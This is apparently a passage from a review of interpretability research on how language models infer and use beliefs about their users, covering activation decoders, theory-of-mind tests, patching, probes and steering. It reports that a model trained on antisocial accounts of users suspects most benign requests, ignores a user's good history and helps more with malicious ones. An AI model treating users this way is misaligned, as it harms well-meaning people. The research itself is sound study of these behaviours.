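Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested whether descriptions reveal traits of a user, such as gender or occupation, that a reader could infer from the context. Scores on this and their other tests improved during training. But they point out that a language model given the full text would probably do well on all of them, so the tests are useful for comparing versions of the method but don't show that the activations provide any information beyond the text.

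Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, made that comparison with Qwen3-8B, a small open model. They used blog posts by people in three age groups and English essays by native speakers of nine languages, and removed texts that gave the answer away. Qwen then guessed the writer's age group or native language, either from the text or from descriptions of its own activations while it read the text. Qwen did better with the descriptions for almost all of the 32 wordings of the question they tried.

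So a model's activations can contain information about a writer that the model doesn't use when asked about them. But some of the improvement might come from the verbaliser, which is also a trained language model and could have done part of the inference. The benefit may also be limited to small models. Claude Opus 4.8, given only the text, was much more accurate than Qwen with the descriptions, so a decoder has less to add when the model under study is strong.

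### Invented details

Many details in these descriptions are false. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the method on a text about Korean historical records, one description named a source the text never mentioned. They found that claims about the general theme were more often true than claims about names or quotations, so they recommend reading the descriptions for themes. Claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were also more reliable, and deleting a true claim harmed the reconstruction more, on average, than deleting a false one.

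Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, evaluated the four versions that Anthropic released for open models. Depending on the model, 76% to 93% of the claims in the descriptions had no support in the text or contradicted it. In one example from their own Qwen version, the text gives a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, but the description gives other names, including Kristopher Ellis. A separate language model given only the descriptions could still answer 79% to 86% of simple questions about the texts, such as their topic or sentiment.

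More training may not solve this problem. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat as training continued. When Lek and colleagues trained their own versions on three open models, invented claims became more common as the reconstructions improved. Bazzani and Mossing reduced false claims by rewarding accurate claims during a short final phase of training. When they did this throughout training, the verbaliser learned to write vaguer descriptions instead.

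All these checks compare a description with the text, which is a poor standard for a user model. If an English message never mentions Russia, Lek and colleagues' method would count the claim that the user is Russian as an invention, even though it might accurately describe what the model believes. Penalising every unsupported claim could remove descriptions of the false beliefs about users that researchers most want to find.

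### Does a good reconstruction make the description true?

Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that a description can contain enough information to identify an activation and still be wrong about what the activation does. Suppose the verbaliser writes "a Russian sailor" whenever a user sounds lonely late at night. The reconstructor can learn to rebuild the activation from that phrase, so the reconstruction error falls even though the conversation has nothing to do with a sailor.

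Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked for hidden codes by paraphrasing the descriptions, reordering them and translating them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, so the information wasn't hidden in the exact wording. But a code can also lie in what a description mentions, and that would survive translation. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) uses a more suitable check, giving the descriptions to a reconstructor that wasn't trained with the verbaliser. If the descriptions help only the original reconstructor, it and the verbaliser have developed a private code.

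Steering tests the meaning more directly. When Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", the descriptions suggested that it planned to rhyme with "rabbit". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rewrote the description to be about a mouse, ran both versions through the reconstructor and used the difference between the results to steer the model. The model changed its rhyme as intended about half the time. Researchers could test the Russian case the same way by changing "native Russian speaker" to "native English speaker" in the description and checking whether the reply returns to English.

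### Predicting what the model will do

An accurate description of a model's beliefs should help someone predict its behaviour. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues collected unexpected behaviours from real conversations and tested which edits to the prompt changed them. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misread a piece of code because of two misleading names, and the error nearly vanished when the researchers changed those names. They then gave Claude Opus 4.8 a conversation and a proposed edit and asked whether the behaviour would change. In some versions of the test, Claude could also consult activation oracles, natural language autoencoders or sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into a fixed set of features.

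None of the tools improved predictions for either of the two models that Karvonen and colleagues studied. The tools' output usually included both the feature that an edit would change and the behaviour, but almost never connected them. Descriptions from the natural language autoencoders included the causal link for only 0.6% of the edits that had an effect. The researchers contrast this with planted secrets, which stand out because nothing in the conversation explains them. An ordinary cause appears in the conversation alongside many things that had no effect.

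Most of these behaviours may not have involved beliefs about the user, and the researchers didn't let the predictor steer the models, so Choi and colleagues' control test remains a separate source of evidence. But the result suggests dividing the work in a case like the Russian reply. A decoder can suggest that the model has misidentified the user's language, but to find out whether the mention of vodka caused the error, researchers still have to remove it from the message and run the model again.

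## How does a model work out what someone else believes?

An activation decoder may indicate that a model represents its user as a Russian speaker, but it can't show how the model inferred this. To study that reasoning, researchers have mostly used short stories in which one character knows something that another doesn't. These stories are simpler than conversations.

### The marble in the basket

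Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to others. Psychologists usually test it in children with the false-belief task. In the task, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room. While she is away, Anne moves the marble to a box. The child is then asked where Sally will look for it. Children who keep Sally's belief separate from the facts answer "in the basket" rather than "in the box", where the marble actually is.

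*Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) cites two conditions for a valid test of theory of mind. The test must require people to distinguish someone else's mental state from their own knowledge, and simpler processes such as keyword matching must not be enough to pass it. The second condition is hard to meet with language models because their training text contains many versions of the Sally-Anne test.

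Michal Kosinski therefore asked an assistant who didn't know the study's hypothesis to write 40 new tasks. GPT-4 solved 75% of them, about as many as six-year-old children, according to *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (2025). Tomer Ullman's reply, *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (2023), slightly altered Kosinski's stories. In one original story, someone finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and so believes it contains chocolate. When Ullman made the bag transparent, so that the person could see the popcorn, GPT-3.5 still answered as if they believed the label.

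That error may have little to do with beliefs, because a model could understand that beliefs depend on what people see and still be wrong about what they see. In *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024) changed the story one step at a time and found that models often failed to infer that someone who sees a transparent container will recognise what is in it.

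Other researchers generated stories in which characters enter, leave, talk and move objects, and searched for ones that models get wrong. On those stories, GPT-4o was right 9% of the time and Llama-3.1-70B was never right, according to Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026) in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*. The search favoured hard stories, so these figures don't show how the models do on typical ones. Adults also fail some altered versions of the classic tests.

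### Predicting people and responding to them

Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, argue that most of these tests measure only "literal" theory of mind, the ability to predict what others will do or think, and not "functional" theory of mind, the ability to adapt to a particular partner. People who can predict a partner usually adapt to them too, but a model might not.

The researchers had models play 100 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that always made the same move. A win scored 1, a tie 0 and a loss −1. They measured each model's regret, which is how much less it earned than the best possible player:

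regret per round = (1/T) · Σ (r*ₜ − rₜ)

Here T is the number of rounds, r* is the best player's score in a round, and r is the model's score. Random play gives a regret of about 1. LLaMA-2 70B Chat correctly predicted 92% of the opponent's moves, but its regret was 0.86. If it had played the winning reply to each of its predictions, its regret would have been 0.12.

The predictions and the moves came from separate prompts, so the model didn't have to predict before it played. *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) added that step in a game where an employee chooses whether to work and an employer chooses whether to inspect. GPT-4.1's average payoff rose from 18.5 to 27.8 points, about the same as people's. Gemini 2.0 Flash also improved, from 14.2 to 22.4, although its predictions were less accurate than a coin toss. A better score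 therefore doesn't prove that a model understands its opponent better. Players that changed their choice more often tended to earn more, so the extra step may have helped partly by making the models less repetitive.

GPT-5 did as well as people in that game without the extra step. It did better than people at rock-paper-scissors against opponents of varying sophistication, though people had only three seconds for each move.

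Tests from 2026 still find large gaps in this ability. *Beyond Sally-Anne* (Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues, 2026) gave two AI players a profession each and asked them to pick the same word from a list of four without communicating. If one player is a nurse who knows that her partner is a sailor, but he doesn't know her profession, both should pick the word that suits a sailor. Gemini 3.1 Pro nearly always did this, while most other models did so 20% to 30% of the time. When neither player knew the other's profession, the best choice was a common word unrelated to either profession. Even Gemini struggled with this unless the prompt told it to consider what the other player knew. In most failures, a player chose the word for its own profession, as if its partner knew that profession too. A chatbot that wrongly assumed a user knew what it knew would leave out information the user needed.

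*EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026) put AI agents in a simulated house where each agent knew different things and could send only a few messages. On the harder tasks, none of seven frontier models completed any task in all three attempts, though they correctly answered 45% of questions about what their partners knew. But the researchers had generated those tasks mostly from examples that models had failed to complete, which would widen the gap between the two scores. On the standard tasks, Gemini Pro unexpectedly did better on the tasks than on the questions, completing 39% of the tasks on average and answering 28% of the questions correctly.

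Models also do badly when beliefs are nested, as in "Anna thinks that Ben thinks that Carla thinks". In *Beyond Belief Nesting* (2026), four frontier models correctly answered 73.5% of questions about one character's belief, but only 20% of questions with four layers. People who couldn't reread the story got about 7% of the four-layer questions right, so failing these questions is weak evidence that a system lacks theory of mind.

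### Copying activations from one run to another

None of these tests shows how a model arrives at a right answer, but activation patching can help researchers find out. They run the model on two versions of a story, copy the activations at one layer and token from one run into the other, and let the second run finish. If the answer changes as a theory of the mechanism predicts, that supports the theory. Unlike steering, which usually adds an average direction, patching transfers what the model computed for one particular text.

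*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) used patching to trace how models answer questions about what characters in short stories believe. In one such story, Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer, then Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee, and the model is asked what Bob believes the bottle contains.

The researchers tested models on ten sets of 100 such questions, with and without sentences stating who can see whom. They then examined the three models that scored above 80% on both kinds, which are the first three in this table:

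| Model | No statement about who sees whom | Statement about who sees whom |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 95% | 92% |
| Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct | 88% | 97% |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 96% | 91% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 72% | 31% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 53% | 39% |

### From Bob to the beer

The model first gives each person, object and drink a label for its order of appearance within its category, which the researchers call an ordering ID. Bob, the bottle and beer each come first, and Carla, the cup and coffee each come second. The model then copies the ordering IDs for Bob and the bottle to the token "beer", so that token's activations record who put the drink where.

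When the question mentions Bob and the bottle, the model copies their marks to the last token of the prompt as well. Attention then finds the matching marks. It compares a query vector q at the later token with a key vector k at each earlier one, and gives each earlier token a weight proportional to

exp(q · k / √d)

where d is the length of the vectors. The copies at the last token and at "beer" produce a large q · k, so the model retrieves what is stored there. What it retrieves at this stage is not the word "beer" but the mark "first drink". It uses that mark in a second search, which retrieves the word. Prakash and colleagues call each of these searches a lookback.

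The best evidence for the intermediate mark comes from a patch that produced an answer neither run had given. In the original run, the model was asked about Carla's cup and answered "coffee", the second drink in the story. In the other run, Carla came first and had filled her cup with tea, so the model answered "tea". The researchers copied the activations at the last token from the tea run into the coffee run. Copying them after layer 56 of Llama-3-70B's 80 layers changed the answer to "tea", so by then the activations carried the word itself. Copying them between layers 34 and 52 changed the answer to "beer", the first drink in the original story, so the activations at those layers must have carried something like "first drink" rather than "tea". The effect was consistent across the 80 pairs of stories used in each experiment.

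So far the model could answer without a concept of belief, by retrieving what Bob put in the bottle. Belief matters more when the story adds that Bob can see what Carla does but she can't see what he does. Bob should then know that the cup contains coffee, but if the model is asked what Carla believes is in the bottle, the right answer is "unknown".

The model uses another lookback. It creates a mark for the sentence about who can see whom, and the tokens of the question use a copy of that mark to retrieve information about the person being watched. Prakash and colleagues took a story in which one character couldn't see the other and patched in activations from a story in which they could, to change the model's answer from "unknown" to the name of the drink. Patching only the sentence about seeing worked between layers 10 and 23, and patching only the question worked after layer 31. Between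 those ranges, the answer changed only when they patched both. We would expect this from a lookback, because the search fails if only one of the two matching marks has changed. The researchers are less sure what the lookback retrieves, but it is probably the other character's ordering ID.

These results explain how the model reaches correct answers under favourable conditions. The researchers patched only stories that the model had answered correctly, and the prompt told it that characters form beliefs only about what they do or see. When the stories had three characters, three objects and three drinks, none of the three models consistently solved the version with statements about seeing.

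### Belief, reality and outdated photographs

A model also has to avoid confusing what a character believes with what is true. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes earlier work in which probes on two small models could detect both a character's belief and what was actually true. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026) investigates the mechanism using stories such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red."

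They found one small part of the activations that holds the colour and another, at the question, that selects between Anna's belief and reality. Copying the colour part changed answers about reality nearly as much as answers about belief. Copying the selecting part switched the answer between blue and red without bringing in a colour from the other story. So a decoder that reads "blue" from these activations may not show whether the model treats blue as the truth or as Anna's mistake.

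Steele and colleagues also show that a model can score well while relying partly on a shortcut. In another of their tasks, Anna paints a cup blue, Ben paints it red, and Carol sees only one of them do it. Qwen2.5-3B correctly named the colour Carol should believe the cup is in 87% of cases, but its accuracy differed by 28 points depending on whether the painter she saw went first or last, because it was partly repeating the latest colour. Researchers can expose this shortcut by reordering the sentences, without looking inside the model, but only if they think to test for it. Patching also tests only the explanations that researchers propose, but it is harder to pass by luck. A model that merely repeated the latest drink would not have been expected to answer "beer" when researchers patched in activations from a story about tea.

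Even a correctly traced mechanism may not be specific to people. Sahin and colleagues compared stories about beliefs with stories about photographs. In one, a food truck is photographed on Elm Avenue and then driven to Juniper Lane. The photograph still shows it on Elm Avenue, just as someone who left before the move would still expect to find it there. They also used Python programs in which a variable either keeps an old value or changes when the original does.

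In Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, largely the same attention heads (the components that carry out attention) responded to outdated records in belief stories, code and photographs. The pattern of their effects on belief stories correlated at 0.90 with the pattern for code and 0.76 with the pattern for photographs. Later heads then retrieved the old or the current answer. Steering the heads with a direction computed from photographs changed answers about beliefs slightly more than steering them with a direction computed from beliefs.

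In people, the right temporoparietal junction, a brain region above and behind the ear, responds more to false beliefs than to false photographs. Sahin and colleagues found no comparable specialisation in the two models they tested, but they used only simple stories and can't rule it out. If models do use the same general mechanism for both, it should help a chatbot whose user has an old train timetable, but success on false-belief tasks would be weak evidence that the model can work out what the user wants or that it understands people more broadly.

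### Moral judgment

Models also seem to make moral judgments using components that serve other kinds of judgment. Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026), in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, patched attention heads in 14 open models, using pairs of phrases such as comforting and mocking a crying child. In each model they selected the ten heads that most affected moral verdicts, then tested them on pairs about manners, prudence, taste and evidence. When the prompt included the word "morally", the heads accounted for the same share of the effect on moral pairs as on the others. When it didn't, they accounted for 90% as large a share.

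The models do use these heads. On 400 scenarios from a separate ethics test, removing them eliminated 37% to 39% of the difference between acceptable and unacceptable conduct, compared with 1% to 3% for ten random heads. But many of the internal features that the researchers first identified as moral responded mainly to the word "morally", so any "moral" feature should also be tested without that word.

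The models could still tell moral questions from other kinds. When asked what a phrase was "a matter of", they chose the same standard as human annotators 81% to 92% of the time. None of this shows whether they can recognize whose standard it is. Each phrase had a version that was agreed to be better, but a chatbot often advises people who disagree about what is better.

### Other people's emotions

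Working out how someone feels requires knowing more than what they have seen. According to appraisal theory in psychology, an emotion depends partly on how a person judges an event, such as whether they find it pleasant and who they think caused it. You will probably be angry if a colleague deletes your report, but you are more likely to feel guilty if you delete it yourself.

*Mechanistic Interpretability of Emotion Inference in Large Language Models* (2025) trained a separate probe at each layer to predict each such judgment from activations. It then compared the directions for pleasantness and for someone else's responsibility with the directions for emotions. *Too Categorical to be Human* (2025) reports that changing a model's representation of these judgments also changes the emotion it infers. So the inference seems to depend partly on how the model represents the situation, not only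 on emotional words.

It also reports that models are more accurate about the emotions that third parties attribute to someone than about the emotions people report in themselves. For example, Ruth felt relieved when her husband died. A model could agree with most observers that a new widow must be devastated and be wrong about her.

### From stories to conversations

Chatbot users usually reveal their beliefs through what they say, often in passing before changing the subject, whereas Sally and Bob are described from outside. *(How) do LLMs track user beliefs?* (2025) tested whether Qwen3-8B tracks such beliefs. GPT-5-mini played users who believed, disbelieved or were unsure of one of 121 claims, such as that honey goes bad. After three to six turns on other topics, the user returned to the claim with a neutral question.

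One probe predicted what the user believed and another predicted whether the claim was true. At the end of the conversation, the belief probe was right 81.7% of the time and the truth probe 78.3%, while word-count classifiers scored 57.9% and 54.5%. But this comparison overstates the belief probe's advantage, because a word-count classifier had scored 86.4% on the messages in which users first revealed their beliefs, and those messages were still part of the conversation. By Garg's definition, the floor is therefore at least 86.4%, so the probe's score doesn't show that the model inferred more than the words revealed.

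The more informative experiment blocked attention from the last token to the message that had revealed the belief. The accuracy of a belief probe retrained under this condition fell to between 38% and 40%, close to the 33% expected from guessing, while the truth probe stayed above 80%. This suggests that the model retrieves the user's belief from the earlier message when needed, much as in the restaurant stories, rather than carrying it forward from turn to turn. The result also shows that information about the user's belief and about the truth of the claim reaches the last token by at least partly different routes. If larger models work the same way, a chatbot that drops old messages to save space could lose information about what its user believes.

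The study couldn't show that the model uses this information. Steering had no reliable effect, and the directions for different claims had little in common. Patching didn't work either, but the author suspected a bug, so that failure is only weak evidence that the model doesn't use the information.

Prakash and colleagues repeated some of their experiments on BigToM, a set of more varied stories, and found the same steps at similar layers, but the model stored the marks in different parts of its activations. A detector built on the restaurant stories might therefore miss the same process in a chat.

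A better test would use two conversations that differ only in the user's early remark about honey. In one, she says she is about to throw out an old jar because she thinks it has gone bad, and in the other she says that honey keeps for years. Researchers would copy the activations for that remark from one run into the other, then ask the model what she thinks about old honey and whether honey goes bad. If the model is tracking her belief, only its answer about what she thinks should change.

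## Do a model's beliefs about people change how it treats them?

A model could register that its user thinks old honey has gone bad and still answer all her questions as it would anyone else's. Often that is right. If someone mentions her arthritis and then asks what temperature water boils at, a probe might detect her approximate age, but her age is irrelevant to the answer. To find out whether a belief about a user affects how the model treats them, researchers have to change the belief and see what else changes. They can edit the model's activations while it runs or train it on different accounts of what people are like.

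### Information the model doesn't use

A layer's activations contain thousands of numbers, and later layers respond to some combinations of them much more than to others. A probe can use any combination that predicts the property, including ones that later layers don't respond to.

In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) tested whether a probe for whether a statement is true relies on the same features that affect the model's answers. They used a sparse autoencoder to break the activations of Gemma 2 9B into features, then listed the features most aligned with the probe and the features that most affected whether the model answered "True" or "False". Only 22 of the top 200 features were on both lists. Removing 16 features on both lists changed 13% of the answers, and removing 54 changed 27%. Removing the same number of features that only the probe relied on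 changed 6%, and removing random ones changed 1%.

Features on both lists were likely to do better because the researchers had selected them partly for their effect on the answer. The more useful result is that the probe's other features mattered little. This also varies between models. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) reports that a concept's category could often be read from Qwen3 14B's activations, but the directions that revealed it only weakly influenced the words the model predicted. Two Llama models did fairly well on both measures.

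### Taking a cue's influence away

Yan, Wu and Le (2026), in *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, tested which information about users affects models' responses. GPT-4o wrote pairs of short conversations on the same topics. In one conversation of each pair, the user's messages hinted at their race, gender or age, for instance by mentioning a Kwanzaa celebration or playground games. Both conversations ended with the same request for five films. Hints that the user was Black or a child changed the recommendations of all five models tested, while hints that the user was white did not change any model's recommendations.

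The researchers then compared the activations for the two conversations in each pair. The more the activations differed, the more the recommendations tended to differ, with a correlation of 0.87 in the strongest case. When a hint had no effect on the recommendations, the correlation was weak.

A correlation can't show that the activations caused the change, so for three of the models the researchers removed the direction associated with a hint while the model wrote its answer. This often reduced the hint's influence more than telling the model to ignore demographics, an instruction that sometimes made the recommendations more stereotypical. When a conversation hinted at two traits, the researchers could remove one without disturbing the other only for some models and traits.

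The models needed this signal to adapt their recommendations, but it may be a response to the mention of Kwanzaa rather than a belief about the user. Testing a prompt about a neighbour's Kwanzaa party would help distinguish between the two.

### Writing a belief into a second copy

Holmov and colleagues tested whether putting a belief into a model is enough to change its answers. Their method, belief self-distillation, uses two copies of the same language model and leaves the parameters of both unchanged.

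They begin by showing the model a conversation and asking multiple-choice questions about the user, with the options in several orders. The averaged answers give a set of probabilities b, such as 80% male and 20% female. Next, the first copy processes the conversation alone. The researchers take its activations h at the last token of one layer, which for Llama is a list of 4,096 numbers, and compress them into a user vector of 128 numbers:

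v = Ah

The second copy receives only a question about the user and never the conversation. The researchers add the user vector to its activations through another table of numbers, B:

h′ = h + Bv

Training adjusts only A and B, so that the second copy's answers b̂ match the first model's. It minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when the two sets of probabilities are identical:

D(b ‖ b̂) = Σ b · log(b / b̂)

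If b is 80/20 and the second copy answers 50/50, the divergence is 0.8 · log 1.6 + 0.2 · log 0.4, or about 0.19. The second copy has no access to the conversation, so everything specific to this user has to pass through the 128 numbers.

The researchers applied the method to Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and OLMo-3-7B, using about 58,000 real conversations and adversarial prompts. They chose 13 attributes, of which five were demographic, such as gender, continent and income. The other eight included the user's trust in AI, emotional state and preferred kind of evidence. The compression lost little information, since probes on the 128 numbers recovered Llama's beliefs with a score of 0.67, compared with 0.70 for probes on all 4,096 and 0.32 for random vectors.

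To change a belief from "male" to "female", they computed a steering direction from user vectors instead of activations and added it through B. They then asked the multiple-choice questions again and counted how many answers had flipped:

| Model | Edit through the user vector | Ordinary steering | Random vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 78% | 21% | 13% |
| Qwen3-8B | 51% | 38% | 27% |
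| OLMo-3-7B | 44% | 21% | 15% |

Much of the improvement seems to come from learning where to write the edit. When the researchers kept the user vector but replaced B with a random table, the edit worked less well for 85 of 86 pairs of beliefs in Llama. This may also explain why editing one layer was enough, while Choi and colleagues' decoder-based steering needed every layer.

The comparison with ordinary steering is biased towards the new method, though, because training had optimised A and B for exactly these multiple-choice questions. The edits were also imprecise. In Llama, they changed 37% of the answers about the other 12 attributes, a higher rate than ordinary steering achieved on the attribute it targeted. Some of this is reasonable, since a model that revises its estimate of someone's education should probably revise its estimate of their income too. But the directions for four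 attributes, including trust in AI and style of interaction, were almost parallel, so editing one of these beliefs largely edits the others.

Changed answers to a questionnaire don't show that a model treats people differently. Holmov and colleagues give examples of different treatment, in which an edit changed a story's protagonist, a film recommendation, or the price of suggested travel, but examples can't show how often this happens. They also measured how often a model refuses requests and found that its belief about the user's intent affects the rate.

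### The default user

The user vectors for different conversations were very similar, and only about a fifth of a typical vector was specific to the user. Holmov and colleagues call the average vector the default user. In all three models, probes classified it as male, European, middle-income, apolitical, emotionally neutral and well-meaning, but with high confidence only for well-meaning.

A model's default assumptions about users matter most for people who reveal little about themselves. If a woman in Lagos asks how much of her salary to save, a model that treats her as a European man may give her figures and products that are useless to her. An average over many conversations doesn't necessarily show what a model assumes when it has no information, because if most users in the collection seem European, the average will be European even if the model assumes nothing about a stranger. Choi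 and colleagues tested what models assume when given no hints and found a tendency towards the United States. A direct test would read the user vector after a message that reveals nothing about the user.

The three models also represented differences between users in similar ways. On a measure of how closely two models agree on which users are similar, where 1 is perfect agreement, they averaged 0.75. The researchers then rotated one model's user vectors to fit a second model's. In conversations where the two models had disagreed about the user, a probe on the second model returned the first model's belief 53% to 54% of the time after this rotation, compared with 30% after a random one.

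This suggests that a tool for reading one model's beliefs might partly work on another. However, the researchers trained all the vectors to answer the same questions about the same 13 attributes, which would make the vectors more alike. They also measured the transfer with probes, so the result doesn't show that the second model would treat the user differently.

### Stated and natural cues

In many studies, researchers tell a model who the user is by adding a sentence to the prompt, such as "I don't have much money" before an unrelated task. Holmov and colleagues' probes trained on such prompts failed on natural conversations. For Llama, their score fell from 0.99 to 0.43, when guessing would score about 0.34. Llama probes trained on natural conversations scored 0.72 on prompts with the added sentence, no lower than on natural conversations.

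Holmov and colleagues conclude that a model can represent a trait differently when it is stated than when it is inferred. A simpler explanation is that their probe learned to detect particular sentences. Each value of an attribute had only four fixed phrasings, and the test prompts used the same four with new tasks. A probe could score 0.99 by detecting those sentences, then fail on real conversations even if the model represented poverty the same way in the prompts and the conversations. Training on hundreds of phrasings and testing on unseen ones would help separate the two explanations. Until then, the result is only weak evidence about how models store beliefs.

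The choice of cue affects studies of behaviour too. In *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026) compared six common kinds of cue, including names and explicit statements, across seven models. The results were highly correlated overall but varied enough to change conclusions about bias. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) found that models' responses differed more between cues for the same group than between groups for the same cue. A claim that a model treats women differently may therefore be true of users with women's names but not of users who say they are women.

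### Would the model ever be in that state?

An edit can also put a model into a state that no conversation would produce. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) illustrate this with a circle in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose the natural activations for one kind of input fill a circle of radius 1, and two inputs give the points (1, 0) and (0, 1). Combining the first coordinate of the first point with the second coordinate of the second gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle because it is 1.41 from the centre. Grant and colleagues found that three common methods of editing real networks, including one based on average differences, also moved activations away from their natural range.

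This does no harm if later layers ignore the unnatural part. But the unnatural part could activate a pathway that is never active in normal use and happens to produce the answer the researchers expected. They would then take the result as support for a mechanism the model doesn't normally use. Grant and colleagues showed that this can happen by building small artificial examples, but they don't show how often it happens in language models.

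Researchers can check how realistic an edit is by comparing the edited activations with natural ones. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026), the edited activations had nearly the same direction and length as the originals, within the range of normal variation. Holmov and colleagues' edits to Llama were often much larger, with strengths from 0.16 to 1.91 times the average length of an activation. They ruled out edits that left more than 15% of answers unreadable, and the random vectors show that size alone doesn't explain the flips. Neither control shows that an edited Llama resembles one that has talked to a different user.

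Another remedy is to edit activations along the path they naturally follow. Suppose the activations for users aged 20, 40 and 60 lie on a curve. A straight line from 20 to 60 would pass through points that no 40-year-old user produces. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) describes a method that follows the curve instead.

### Changing what a model has read about people

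Retraining avoids this problem because the model forms its own activations from the messages it receives. In *Social Priors*, Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) changed the text about AI users that a model was trained on, then tested how it treated people. They define a social prior as a model's general expectations about its users' intentions before it interacts with a particular user.

They drew 1,625 scenarios from OpenAI's and Anthropic's public reports on how people use AI, each with a field, a role and a task. Another language model then wrote news articles, policy briefs, forum threads and other documents about these scenarios. Every document had four versions, which shared the task, setting and names but differed in the motive they gave most AI users: helping others, exploiting others, advancing themselves legitimately, or just finishing the task. In one policy brief, researchers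 use AI to review the literature. In the prosocial version they want to make findings accessible to the public, and in the antisocial version they leave out contrary evidence to mislead funders.

Kumar and colleagues trained separate copies of Qwen3-32B to predict the text of each set, which contained about 12,400 documents, and repeated the training three times per set. They did the same with OLMo-3.1-32B.

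The antisocial model, a copy of Qwen trained on antisocial accounts of users, chose the antisocial description of users in 98% of its answers, compared with 7% for the original Qwen. Because a model might only be repeating its training text, the researchers also told the models that they had just learned something false and should answer from common sense. The models' estimates of users' motives still differed. A truth probe trained on unrelated statements about cities and translations also rated each model's own account of users as truer than the other three accounts.

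The effect spread beyond AI users. On a questionnaire about trust in people generally, the original model averaged 4.0 out of 5 and the antisocial model 1.7. The antisocial model also described the world as less good and less safe than the original did.

### Ten dollars

In the trust game, a model has $10 and decides how much to send to another player. The amount triples, and the other player may return some of it. Kumar and colleagues varied who the other player was and what the model knew about their past exchanges. The clearest difference appeared when the record showed ten exchanges in which the player had returned little. In another version, a random device with the same record decided how much to return:

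| Qwen model | Sent to a person | Sent when a device decides |
|---|---|---|
| Original | $3.93 | $3.64 |
| Prosocial | $4.30 | $5.40 |
| Antisocial | $0.08 | $7.19 |

The antisocial model's distrust was specific to people, and stronger toward AI users. If it had just become reluctant to part with money, it would have sent little in both cases. After ten generous exchanges, it sent $7.30 to an ordinary person but $3.70 to an AI user, while the prosocial model sent about $8.60 to each.

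Other results fit less well. With no record, the antisocial model sent strangers $3.47, which was less than the prosocial model sent but more than the original model's $1.54. The training may have raised transfers for reasons unrelated to trust, so the fair comparison is between the two trained models. The prosocial model sent nothing after three bad exchanges but $4.30 after ten, although ten are stronger evidence of bad intentions. The antisocial model also sent AI users with generous records less than half as much as the prosocial model did, even though the two models predicted similar returns. As with rock-paper-scissors, a model's predictions about a partner may not determine its moves.

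OLMo's results partly differ from Qwen's. Its prosocial version also sent strangers more than its antisocial version, $3.40 against $1.10, but expected slightly less back. The antisocial version sent less than the original model, as one would expect from distrust. It also sent more when a device decided, but still less than the prosocial version, so OLMo didn't show the reversal in Qwen's table.

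### Suspicion of ordinary users

Kumar and colleagues also gave the Qwen models everyday requests in benign, malicious and ambiguous versions. The antisocial model attributed bad intent to 78% of the benign requests, compared with at most 2% for the other models. For ambiguous requests the figures were 99% and at most 23%.

In some trials, the model first saw five earlier requests by the same fictional user, which were either helpful or exploitative. For ambiguous requests, this history made no difference to the antisocial model, but the other three trained models were 26 to 29 percentage points more suspicious after an exploitative history than after a helpful one.

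A strong prior alone wouldn't justify that. Suppose a model starts out 99% sure that a user has bad intent, and that five helpful requests are 20 times as likely to come from a well-meaning user as from an exploitative one. Those requests should lower the odds of bad intent from 99:1 to about 5:1, or 83%. The antisocial model seems to have disregarded the evidence about the individual, even though it responded to a player's record in the trust game. This is worse for a user than a pessimistic first impression, because good behaviour wouldn't correct it.

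The suspicious model was slightly less willing than the original to help with benign requests and more willing to help with malicious ones, so suspicion did not make it more careful.

The antisocial model also flattered people less, and its answers to requests for advice had the lowest scores for validating the user and accepting their view of the situation. This was unexpected because Cheng and colleagues had linked flattery to the assumption that a user wants validation, and the antisocial model made that kind of assumption more readily than the others. One request came from a woman who didn't feel like helping her husband negotiate a discount on a car repair. The original model described her as seeking balance in the relationship, but the antisocial model described her as using the task for "emotional leverage". Words about manipulation or deception appeared in 36% of the antisocial model's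 descriptions of users, and in 8% or less of the other models' descriptions.

The original model tended to give more validating answers when its estimate that the user wanted validation was higher (a correlation of 0.31), but this correlation vanished in the antisocial model. OLMo's antisocial version also scored lowest on validation. A plausible explanation is that a model has less reason to please someone it regards as a manipulator. The effect of one belief about a user can therefore depend on the model's other beliefs about them, and an experiment that edits a single belief could miss this.

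### Five agents and a lake

The last game tests cooperation. Five AI agents share a lake with 100 tons of fish. Each month they choose their catches privately, then see the results and talk. The remaining fish double in number, up to 100 tons, so if each agent takes 10 tons, the 50 tons left become 100 again. The researchers counted how many groups still had fish to catch in the twelfth month:

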